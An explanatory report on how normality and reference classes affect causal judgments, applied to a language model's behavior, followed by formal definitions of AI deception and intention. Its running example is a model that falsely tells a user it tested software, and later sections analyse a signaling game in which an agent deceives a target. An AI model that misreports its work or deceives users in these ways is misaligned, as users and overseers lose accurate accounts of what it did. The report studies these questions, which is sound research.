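# The reference-class problem for statistical normality of a trained model's behavior

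## How does normality enter a judgment about what caused an outcome?

The reference-class problem for statistical normality of a trained model's behavior is the problem of choosing which cases to compare an AI model's action with when judging whether it was usual or unusual. The choice matters because, on some theories of causation, an abnormal act is more of a cause of what follows than a normal act is, and people rely on judgments about causes when they decide who is responsible. Suppose a model falsely tells a user that it has tested a piece of software, and the user believes it. Whether the false statement was unusual depends on which cases it is compared with, and two reasonable choices may lead to different verdicts about what caused the user's mistake. No established literature treats the problem under this name. The theory of causation behind it was developed through examples such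 as fires, poisonings and dead flowers, and applying it to AI models extends it.

This report concerns language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first pretrain a model, adjusting its numerical parameters until it predicts well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it on a narrower set of examples and training episodes, called the fine-tuning distribution, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. After they deploy the model, or release it to users, deployment logs record its conversations and actions. The pretraining text, the fine-tuning distribution, the deployment logs and the behavior of comparable models each provide a standard of what is usual.

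### Causes and structural equations

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about. "The lightning caused this fire" is a claim of actual causation, while "smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim. The traditional starting point is the but-for test, which says that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test goes back at least to David Hume in 1748, and courts still use it in injury cases. Philosophers call a statement about what would have happened a counterfactual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, the most popular way to connect counterfactuals with causation is now a system of structural equations, which describe how each variable in a model depends on the others.

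Take a forest that burns down after lightning has struck a tree and an arsonist has dropped a lit match. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, let MD be 1 if the arsonist drops the match, and let FF be 1 if there is a forest fire. If either source of fire is enough, the equation for the fire is

FF = max(L, MD).

If the wood is so wet that a forest fire (FF) takes both lightning (L) and a dropped match (MD), the equation is FF = min(L, MD). The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. L and MD determine FF, but a fire that starts some other way does not make lightning strike. L, MD and FF are endogenous variables, which get their values inside the model. The factors that determine the weather and the arsonist's motives are represented by an exogenous variable U, whose value comes from outside. A particular value u of U is called a context, and in a model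 without feedback loops it determines the values of all the other variables.

An intervention overrides an equation. To find out what would have happened without the match, we replace the equation for MD with MD = 0 and solve again. With FF = max(L, MD), the forest still burns because of the lightning. It also burns if we remove the lightning and keep the match. By the but-for test, then, neither caused the fire, which is absurd. The test also fails when one cause produces the outcome before another can. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, so the shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw.

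Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, proposed a repair in 2001 and revised it in 2005. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes the resulting family of definitions as by far the most influential accounts of causation. In the 2005 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a model M and a context u, when three conditions hold:

- AC1. Both happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
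- AC2. One can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find values x′ for X and w for W, such that
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, and
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the values that the variables in Z actually had.
- AC3. X is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

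The sign ⊨ means "it is true, in this model and context, that", square brackets enclose interventions, and ¬ means "not". X may be one variable or several. Clause (a) is the but-for test, except that the surroundings may be changed too. Clause (b) limits those changes by requiring the outcome to return when the candidate cause is restored, even if only some of the changes to the surroundings are made and other variables on the causal path are held at their actual values. AC3 excludes irrelevant details. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire.

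To test the lightning, we put MD in W and set it to 0. With no match and no lightning there is no fire, so (a) holds. With lightning there is a fire whether or not the match drops, so (b) holds, and the lightning is a cause. The match is a cause by the same reasoning. The altered world with no lightning, no match and no fire is called the witness. A witness is a world where the candidate cause is changed and the outcome is gone, which shows the candidate to be a cause. Clause (b) rules out Billy's throw as a cause. If Suzy does not throw, whether the bottle breaks does depend on Billy, but in the actual world his rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws.

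Halpern changed the definition again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which lets other variables be held fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, the lightning and the match together are the cause of the fire, and each is part of that cause.

### Two stories with the same equations

An assassin plans to poison his victim's coffee but decides at the last minute not to. A bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralized any poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused his survival. But let N be 1 if the assassin adds no poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. Then VS = max(N, B), which has the same form as the equation for the forest fire. The 2005 definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of survival, just as it counts the lightning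 as a cause of the fire, because survival would have depended on the antidote if there had been poison.

Any definition that depends on the equations alone must give the same answer in both stories. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) calls this the problem of isomorphism. It also discusses the problem of disagreement, in which people who accept the same equations for a case still differ over what caused the outcome. The paper proposes addressing both problems by adding information about what is normal.

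The antidote story alone does not show that structural equations need to be supplemented with a normality ordering. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that adding a variable for whether any poison was neutralized removes the unwanted verdict. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, also criticizes the arguments for adding such an ordering. Disagreement about causes is harder to remove by changing the model, since the parties may already share one. Experiments have also found that people rate a professor who takes a pen against the rules as more of a cause of a shortage than an assistant who takes one with permission, though both acts play the same part in the equations.

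### Defaults, typicality and two kinds of norm

Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish several meanings of "normal". A default is the value we assume a variable has when we have no special information. For example, we assume that Tweety flies if we know only that Tweety is a bird, but we drop that assumption when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Something is typical of a kind if it is both frequent in that kind and characteristic of it, as flight is of birds. A statistical norm is what is usually done. A prescriptive norm is what ought to be done, and it may come from morality, law, an institution's policy or a thing's design. A misfiring car engine, for example, is not working as it ought to, though the failure is not a moral one.

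What most people do can differ completely from what they should do, since most people may break a rule. Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, nonetheless conjecture that frequency and duty affect causal judgments in roughly similar ways, and they deliberately leave "normality" ambiguous between the two. People do confuse them. Less than a century ago, teachers often forced left-handed pupils to write with the right hand, as if what most people do were what everyone should do. That example shows both how natural the confusion is and why one should be suspicious of it.

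Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, object to the ambiguity of "normality." They accept that normality influences causal judgment, but they would represent statistical normality with ordinary probabilities and norms with a separate set of numbers for how things ought to go. This makes it easier to see which part of a verdict comes from frequencies. The single ordering is simpler, and more of the examples below use it.

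### A witness must be normal enough

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller observed in 1986 that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change something exceptional that led up to it rather than something routine. Suppose a man leaves work at 5:30 as usual, runs into unusually bad traffic and gets home ten minutes late. He will blame the traffic. Leaving at 5:20 would also have got him home on time, but hardly anyone would call his 5:30 departure the cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, turned this observation into a formal rule by giving each possible world a numerical rank, higher for less normal worlds. Halpern's later work with Hitchcock replaced the numbers with a looser ordering.

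A world, in this theory, is an assignment of a value to every endogenous variable. It need not obey the equations, so a dropped match with no lightning and no fire is a world. An extended causal model is a triple (S, F, ≽), where S lists the variables and their possible values, F contains the equations, and ≽ is a partial preorder on worlds, called the normality ordering. The notation s ≽ t means that s is at least as normal as t, s ≻ t means that s is strictly more normal, and s ≡ t means that the two are equally normal. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ≽ t and t ≽ r, then s ≽ r. Some pairs may be incomparable, which differs from a tie because one is not prepared to rank them at all.

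Halpern and Hitchcock give a rough guideline for ordering worlds by normality, based on how typical their variables' values are. World s is more normal than world t if some variables have more typical values in s and none has a less typical value. If each world is more typical in some respect, the two are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to weigh one respect against the other. Obeying the equations counts as typical unless there is reason to think otherwise.

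The amended definition of a cause adds one requirement to clause (a) of the 2005 version and keeps the rest unchanged. The witness, which is the world s that results from the interventions, must be at least as normal as the actual world s_u in context u (s ≽ s_u). Halpern had considered requiring the witness to be strictly more normal, but rejected the idea because of how it handles elections. Under that requirement, if A beats B by six votes to five and all voting patterns are equally normal, no voter for A would be a cause of A's victory.

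The requirement that a witness be at least as normal as the actual world gives different results in the two stories. Lightning strikes and dropped matches are both atypical, so a world with neither is more normal than the actual one, and both remain causes of the fire. In the coffee story, adding poison and adding an antidote are both atypical. The actual world has the antidote but no poison, while the witness has the poison but no antidote, so the two worlds are incomparable. The witness is therefore not at least as normal as the actual world, and the antidote is not a cause. The same requirement applies unchanged to Halpern's 2015 definition, where it stops the antidote from being even part of a cause.

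This result requires the witness and the actual world to be incomparable in normality. Under the ranks printed in Halpern's 2008 paper, any world with either poison or antidote but not both has rank 1. The witness therefore ties with the actual world and passes, so the antidote counts as a cause, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

Some readers also objected that poisoning drinks is typical of assassins. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that poisoning is morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's perspective. If poisoning were the typical value, the witness would be more typical than the actual world in both respects, and by their own guideline the antidote would be a cause of survival. The two views share the same equations and events, but differ in whether the man is compared with assassins or with people who come near a cup of coffee.

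Candidate causes can also be graded by normality. A candidate may have several witnesses, and its best witness is one that no other is more normal than. The more normal a candidate's best witness is, compared with those of its rivals, the more readily people should call that candidate a cause. Suppose a fire needed both a lit match and oxygen. The witness for the match is a world with oxygen but no lit match, which is ordinary. The witness for the oxygen is a world without oxygen, which is highly abnormal, so people name the match as the cause and treat the oxygen as background. In a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, the oxygen becomes a good candidate too.

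Causes are graded relative to one another, so an act can become a weaker cause even if the act itself stays the same. Suppose Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Halpern and Hitchcock, following the law, treat carelessness as less atypical than negligence, and malice as more atypical than either. Anne's negligence therefore has the better witness and is the stronger cause if Bob was careless, but Bob's malice is the stronger cause if he threw the cigarette maliciously.

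### The unwatered flowers

While a homeowner is on vacation, the weather turns hot, her neighbor does not water the homeowner's flowers, and they die. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbor waters, and D be 1 if the flowers die. The equation is D = H × (1 − W), and in the actual world H = 1, W = 0 and D = 1. By the 2005 definition, both the heat and the neighbor's omission are causes. The witnesses are the cool world (H = 0, W = 0, D = 0) for the heat and the watered world (H = 1, W = 1, D = 0) for the omission.

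Philosophers disagree about this case, and nobody disputes the equation. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are ever causes. Halpern and Hitchcock represent their view as an ordering on which absences are always more typical than positive events:

cool ≻ actual ≻ watered.

The world with cooler weather passes the test and the world where the neighbor waters the flowers does not, so the heat caused the flowers' death and the neighbor's failure to water them did not. Awkwardly, this requires a way to decide what counts as an absence. For example, a film hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath can be described either as doing something or as merely failing to breathe.

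Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give omissions a secondary status. Their view ranks the cool world as more normal than the watered world, which is at least as normal as the actual one (cool ≻ watered ≽ actual). Both witnesses are now admissible, but the heat's is more normal, so the omission is a weaker cause. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that omissions are causes in the full sense. Their view follows from narrowing the gap in normality between the cool and watered worlds until, at the limit, the two are equally normal (cool ≡ watered). But then every other neighbor on the street, including those nobody asked, is also a cause of the dead flowers.

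Sarah McGrath holds that the answer depends on what the neighbor was obliged to do. If the neighbor had promised to water the flowers, the watered world is at least as normal as the actual one, and her omission is a cause. If she had no such duty and nobody could reasonably have expected her to water them, the actual world is more normal, and her omission is not a cause. Of the four positions, this seems closest to how people talk about neighbors, and it is the only one that requires facts about this particular neighbor.

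Halpern and Hitchcock offer no rule for cases where prescriptive and statistical norms conflict. Jonathan Livengood asked them about a neighbor who has agreed to water the flowers but is notoriously unreliable. Her failure to water them is abnormal by the prescriptive norm but expected by the statistical norm. The case raises the question of whether a person could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she is no less morally culpable, but that people may call her less of a cause and assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for relying on her. They leave the matter to experiment and moral argument.

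### Does this make causation subjective?

If the ordering can determine whether an omission killed the flowers, causation can seem like a matter of opinion. Halpern and Hitchcock describe the worry that causation would be subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, dependent on context, and vague. In an older tradition that supports this worry, John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that we have no right to single one out. Lewis called singling one out "invidious discrimination".

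They reply that the objectivity lies in the equations, which describe what would happen under interventions. Once somebody has chosen the variables, there is a fact about which equations are right, and one could in principle check it by experiment. The normality ordering does not change any of those counterfactuals. Actual causation is a more specialized notion that people use after the event to attribute an outcome to something, often to assign moral or legal responsibility, and norms have a proper place there. On this account, Mill is right about causal structure but should not have expected everyday uses of "cause" to be equally evenhanded.

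In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) admit that the choice of variables is already partly subjective and that normality makes the problem worse, because a modeler can defeat any claim that A caused B by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness. They respond that modelers must give reasons for their rankings. A lawyer who says that a defendant did or did not cause some harm has to defend the norms behind the claim, and the law supplies many of them. For example, if a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash and did not meet the legal standard of strength, we may call it a cause of the death. If it met the standard and broke under extreme force, we blame the circumstances of the crash instead. Halpern and Hitchcock do not expect such considerations always to single out one correct normality ordering.

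That defense is fair where contracts, statutes and job descriptions already exist, but it helps less with frequencies. Halpern and Hitchcock grant that statistical norms, unlike the others, are arguably objective. But counting what usually happens does not avoid the dispute, because every count is over some set of cases, and the assassin who is unusual among coffee drinkers may be ordinary among assassins.

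## Why does a frequency of behavior need a reference class?

A frequency is a fraction, and its denominator is the number of cases that somebody has decided to count. The simplest theory that identifies probability with frequency makes this part of the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls it finite frequentism. To find how probable an attribute A is, we choose a finite reference class B and work out what share of its members have A:

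P(A in B) = (members of B that have A) / (members of B).

The reference class is the set of cases we count over. The formula gives an individual a probability only once we put it in a class, and every individual belongs to many classes.

### One man, several death rates

The English logician John Venn described this problem in the nineteenth century. Suppose John Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer, and we want to know whether he will live another year. In Venn's illustrative figures, 98 in 100 men of thirty survive the year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. All three figures can be accurate, yet they give different answers for Smith. True statements about *all* members of a class never conflict like this. If no man with Smith's kind of cancer lives five years, Smith will not either, however long other residents of India live. Each new attribute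 we discover puts Smith in another class, so the reason for choosing one class must come from something other than more facts about him.

Venn thought the problem mild when one class lies inside another, since the figures then seldom differ much and the narrower class fits the case better. The trouble is worse when the classes cross. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define the problem for this second kind of case. An individual e belongs to two classes S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and the frequency of some property F differs between them:

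Pr[F | S₁] ≠ Pr[F | S₂].

Their example is a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only ten paid for. Ten of those present were Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with everyone there, 10% with the Scouts and 33% with the Canadians. (Oddly, the printed figures settle his case. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so at least one payer was both, and that can only be Alfred. With eleven payers the puzzle stands.)

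The most specific class would be the most relevant, but it contains only Alfred. Roth and Tolbert describe this as a trade-off. If we insist on cases exactly like his, we have nothing to count, and once we allow differences, we can allow them in many ways. They argue that the difficulty shrinks when a statistical model makes predictions about many people at once, but they do not claim to remove it for a single person.

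Some classes are useless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a class consists of the author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest. Half of its members are less than seven feet tall, but nobody would take one half as the author's probability of being that short. Larger classes don't solve the problem. Hans Reichenbach and others identified probability with the value that a frequency approaches in an infinite series, but that value can depend on the order of the series. Half of the whole numbers seem to be even, but if we list them as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, the frequency of even numbers approaches one quarter.

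### Hájek's argument

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that defining probability as something other than frequency does not avoid the problem, because versions of the main alternatives have reference-class problems of their own. On the classical theory, a probability is the number of favorable possibilities divided by the total number of equally possible ones, so it depends on how we list them. For two coin tosses, the probability of two heads is 1/3 if we list the possible numbers of heads (zero, one or two) and 1/4 if we list the four possible sequences. On the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis, so it changes with the evidence. On the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of an arrangement to produce a result, so we have to say which features belong to the arrangement.

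Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of belief. If beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, we don't need a reference class, but we also have no guidance on what to believe about John Smith. If beliefs must also match known frequencies, we have to say which ones. Hájek calls the accounts that avoid the reference-class problem "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's inferences or actions.

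He then separates two problems. The metaphysical one asks what *the* probability of an event is, and he thinks we can dissolve it. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Hájek takes conditional probability, rather than unconditional probability, as basic. Smith then has one probability of surviving given that he is thirty and another given that he has cancer, and there is no further fact about his probability of surviving for either to contradict. Hájek concedes that this leaves the epistemological problem of which probability should guide our expectations.

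The same division applies to normality. Halpern and Hitchcock write s ≽ t without naming a class. If the ordering rests on frequencies, it should include one, as in s ≽_B t. Two people who disagree about whether a model's act was normal may both be right if they are using different classes. But the test for a cause uses a single ordering, so somebody still has to choose a class.

### Whose behavior, and in which circumstances?

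Part of choosing a reference class for an AI model is deciding whose behavior to count. For the model that falsely tells a user it has tested some software, we could count the behavior of the people who wrote the pretraining text, the behavior shown in the fine-tuning examples, the model's own behavior, or that of other models. An agent-level norm is what this particular agent usually does in such a situation, and a population-level norm is what members of its group usually do.

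We also have to decide which circumstances to count, such as all prompts (a prompt is the text given to a model), similar programming tasks, or only the exact context, meaning everything the model had received up to that point. The two choices are largely independent. We can give other models the same text and count what they do, or count what this model does across all its work. But some combinations have no cases to count. For example, the pretraining text is very unlikely to contain a person who was in this exact conversation.

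Suppose the model makes such a false claim in 1 of 10,000 of all its conversations, in 1 of 50 programming tasks, in 6 of 10 programming tasks where the testing tool has failed, and in 19 of 20 reruns of this conversation. These figures are invented, but all four could be true of the same model at the same time. The behavior goes from very rare to happening almost every time, even though each class lies inside the one before it, which Venn considered the mild case.

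### Running the same case again

With a person, the series would stop before its last step, because nobody can return a person to the same state of mind and repeat the conversation a thousand times. We can do this with a language model. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the software draws a token according to those probabilities. If we fix the model's weights (its numerical parameters), the context x and the sampling settings, then a response y made of tokens y₁, …, yₙ has the probability

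p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The probability of an act A, such as falsely claiming to have run a test, is the sum of p(y | x) over all responses y that amount to A. A single act by a model therefore has a meaningful probability, provided we say what we are holding fixed, whereas the frequency theorist Richard von Mises held that the probability of a single person's death has no meaning.

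Nobody can add up all possible responses, so researchers estimate the sum. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose running the task N times in fresh sessions with the same model, prompt and settings, grouping answers that mean the same thing, and dividing the number of answers in each group by N. The grouping requires a decision about what counts as the same act, such as whether "I ran the tests" and "everything passes" belong together. They caution that the result holds only for that model, prompt and configuration, and that rare outcomes may never appear in the sample. An act with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of not occurring in 1,000 runs.

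Estimating a small probability therefore takes many runs. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and searched them for seven easily recognized behaviors, such as swearing or mentioning ChatGPT. A behavior with a probability of 1 in 100,000 should appear about 500 times among the responses to one prompt, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 4.5% of its value (1/√500).

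Even with the same model and settings, the rates depended heavily on the prompt. The model mentioned ChatGPT in about 1 of 100,000 replies to a request for a wrestling story, and in about 1 of 270 replies to a question about making an AI video of a speech. These are the lowest and highest rates among the 12 of 20 prompts that produced at least 500 mentions. The other eight produced fewer, so the full range is wider.

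Some methods take less compute. In one, importance sampling, researchers build an altered version q of the original model p that shows the behavior more often, then correct for the alteration by giving each response that shows the behavior the weight p(y | x) / q(y | x). The average of these weights, counting every other response as zero, estimates the original probability. This works well only if q produces the behavior in roughly the forms the original model would. Xun and colleagues compared many ways of building q and found none that both took little compute and reproduced those forms faithfully. Rewriting the model's instructions took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples matched those results only after about a million runs.

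### Why the exact context is not the natural choice

The exact-context probability may be an appealing standard of normality for a model because it is well defined and measurable. It also removes one side of Roth and Tolbert's trade-off, because we can fill the most specific class with as many reruns as our compute allows. But the shortage of cases was also what stopped us from narrowing the class further, so without it we can narrow until only the exact context is left.

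When the reference class is the exact context, whatever the model habitually does is normal. If the model makes the false claim in 19 of 20 reruns, the false claim is normal and an honest report would be the exception. A witness must be at least as normal as the actual world, so if nothing else separates the two worlds, the world with the honest report fails the test and the false claim does not count as a cause of the user's mistake. If the model had made the claim in only 1 of 20 reruns, the same witness would pass. This standard therefore excuses a model for misleading people in a situation because it does so reliably. The notoriously unreliable neighbor raised the same problem, except that here the record comes from a single situation. The exact-context frequency is still useful for predicting the model's behavior because it distinguishes a habit from a fluke, but it is much less suitable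 as a standard for judging the habit.

The frequency of a behavior also changes with the sampling settings. One setting, temperature, controls how strongly the software favors probable tokens. If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. With greedy decoding, the limit at temperature zero, the software always takes the more probable token. The model is then deterministic and does the same thing every time in exactly the same context, so each of its acts has a frequency of one and none is abnormal. A coin tossed only once raises the same difficulty for the frequency theory of probability, since its frequency of heads is 0 or 1 however biased it is.

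Random sampling does not avoid this result. The random draws come from a number generator, and if we count its starting state as part of the circumstances, the output is again determined. Similarly, a context u in the technical sense used with structural equations determines the value of every variable. The class of cases that match u in every respect contains only one course of events, so nothing in it can be unusual. To call an act abnormal, we must leave some facts about the case out of the description of the class, and the exact context does not determine which ones.

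### Changing the prompts changes the quantity

A wider class raises a different question, which is how much weight each context should get. Let D(x) be the share of the class that consists of context x. The rate of act A in the class is then

p_D(A) = Σₓ D(x) × p(A | x).

The model and its settings determine p(A | x), the probability of behavior A given prompt x, but whoever defines the reference class chooses D, the distribution over prompts. By choosing D, we can move the overall rate of A to any value between the lowest and highest values of p(A | x). Even defining the class as "all prompts" does not determine the rate, because there is no obvious way to weight every possible piece of text.

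Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show how much this can matter. They studied two wasteful behaviors: responses of 20,000 tokens or more and responses that are almost entirely repetition. They needed a D that other researchers could reproduce, so they generated prompts from a second model, called the surrogate. Their procedure draws 200 random numbers, uses fixed matrices to turn them into 40 points in the space where the surrogate represents its tokens, takes the token nearest to each point, and joins the 40 tokens into a prompt. Nothing in this procedure makes the prompt meaningful. Different surrogates arrange their tokens differently, so each produces its own distribution of prompts.

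Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models using greedy decoding. Each prompt therefore either triggers the behavior or does not, and the measured rate depends only on how many prompts trigger it. The table gives some of their estimates for responses of at least 20,000 tokens.

| Model tested | Surrogate: the model itself | Surrogate: Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.000 | 1.000 |
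| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

Changing the prompts cuts Nemotron Nano's rate by a factor of almost sixty, the largest change in the study, and raises Mistral's nearly fivefold. Nemotron Nano looks far worse than Mistral in the first column but far better in the second. Only the second column uses the same prompts for every model. On those prompts, the ten models' rates range from 0.0013 to 1.

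Eshra and colleagues conclude that a new surrogate changes the quantity being measured, and that the model has no intrinsic failure rate independent of the prompts. They recommend using the same surrogate when comparing models, and they say that none of these figures estimates how often the behavior occurs in real use.

They also had to measure rates too small for ordinary sampling. Their method starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest responses. It makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, and accepts a change only if the response stays above the length that marked off the top tenth. This yields a new set of 1,000 drawn from the worst tenth of the distribution, and the procedure repeats. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of two proprietary models they tested, the successive cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last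 set reached 20,000. The estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335.

It took 3,700 runs, and ordinary sampling would have found about one such response in that many. Eshra and colleagues compared the method with ordinary sampling in four configurations, and the results agreed in all four. They do not claim that the method is accurate for probabilities much smaller than the ones in that comparison.

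Runaway length is very different from deception, but the formula for p_D(A) is the same for any act. Their conclusion needs one qualification. Although the average over prompts is not intrinsic to a model, the full set of values p(A | x), one for each context x, is a property of the model and its settings. When those values vary little, the choice of prompts has little effect on the average. For example, Phi-4-reasoning ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts from each surrogate. The rate of false claims to have tested software is unlikely to be so uniform, since a model has little occasion to make one unless someone has asked it for working code.

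## Does calling an act deception already require a comparison?

Judging whether an act was deception involves comparing it with something the agent could have done instead, regardless of how common that alternative is. Knowing how often a model falsely claims to have tested software therefore does not tell us whether any of those claims was deception. The normality ordering bears on the separate question of how far an act caused the false belief.

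Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows why frequency is not enough to establish deception. He imagines a machine that flips two coins, one to decide whether to trade on insider information and the other to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, which looks like deceit. Biasing the coins could make this happen as often or as rarely as we like, but the machine would still not be choosing its answer because of the effect on the user.

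### Three conditions for deception

Francis Rhys Ward, a computer scientist, and three colleagues published a definition in 2023 that supplies what the coins lack. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) restate it in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, an agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
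3. S does not believe φ.

Here, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ was false. This definition is behavioral, so we can test for belief without settling whether a machine has a mind. An agent can deceive by leaving something out or by saying something true. A model that gets a fact wrong does not deceive anyone if its own actions rely on the same mistake.

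Condition 1 requires that S intend to cause T's decision, whereas we usually think of a deceiver as intending to cause the false belief. The two intentions are close, since the definition identifies beliefs through decisions. But T may have picked up the falsehood elsewhere, so meeting the three conditions does not prove that S caused the false belief.

Some researchers prefer to define deception without reference to intention. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, call a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the signaler's own, acts rationally on it, and thereby brings the signaler an actual or potential gain in utility (a number for how good an outcome is for an agent). This avoids attributing intentions to a machine, but it still requires a comparison, because a gain is relative to a baseline and the definition does not specify one.

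### Intention as a comparison of policies

The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that AI has no agreed formal definition of intention. It describes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's three forms of intention: intending to do something later, doing something intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the third.

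Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed regardless. In general, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that alternative been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

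The formal version compares policies. A policy π is a rule that says what the agent does given what it observes. REF(π), the reference set, contains other policies that the agent could have followed, called reference policies. A setting fixes all the exogenous variables, like a context in the theory of actual causation. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in a setting e if there are a set of variables Y that includes O, a collection W of settings for each variable in Y (with e among those for O), and a policy π′ in REF(π) such that

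E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with Y fixed at its values under π in the settings W].

E is the expected value, or probability-weighted average. The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the reference policy π′ if the outcomes in Y were guaranteed. When the inequality holds, those outcomes are enough to explain why the agent did not choose π′.

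A minimality condition also requires that no smaller Y, and no smaller collection of settings, satisfy the inequality. This removes side effects. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single reason would have been enough. Her donation also signs her up for a newsletter. Y must include all three reasons, but we can drop the newsletter without affecting the inequality, so she does not intend to receive it.

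### The war game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply this kind of definition to a small game. A signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaler knows which. The target sees whether the signaler defends or retreats, then decides whether to attack. The signaler gets 2 units of utility if the target does not attack, and 1 unit for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target wants to attack only a weak signaler.

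In the equilibrium that the paper studies, the signaler always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Neither can do better by changing its policy alone. An honest signaler would defend when strong and retreat when weak. The game's payoffs give these expected utilities for the signaler:

| Signaler's policy | Target attacks after a retreat | No attack, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
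| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Always defending prevents every attack and suits the signaler's type nine times in ten, so it earns an average of 2 + 0.9 = 2.9. The honest policy earns 3 when the signaler is strong but only 1 when it is weak, because the target then attacks, so its average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the target never attacked, the honest policy would earn 3 every time.

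With the honest policy as the reference, the inequality fails if nothing is guaranteed, since 2.9 is more than 2.8. It holds if we guarantee that the target does not attack, since 2.9 is less than 3.0. The signaler therefore intends to prevent an attack. An honest strong signaler defends and the target leaves it alone, so by minimality we only need to guarantee peace in the weak setting. This means the signaler has the intention only when it is weak, which happens in one game out of ten.

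The other two conditions for deception hold in the same games. The target holds back as if it had seen a strong signaler, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one, so it falsely believes that the signaler is strong. The signaler does not believe this, because it would defend whether it observed that it was strong or weak. (The paper prints "weak" instead of "strong" when checking this condition.) The signaler does not believe that it is weak either by the same behavioral test, although it has observed its type, but the definition requires only that it lack the false belief.

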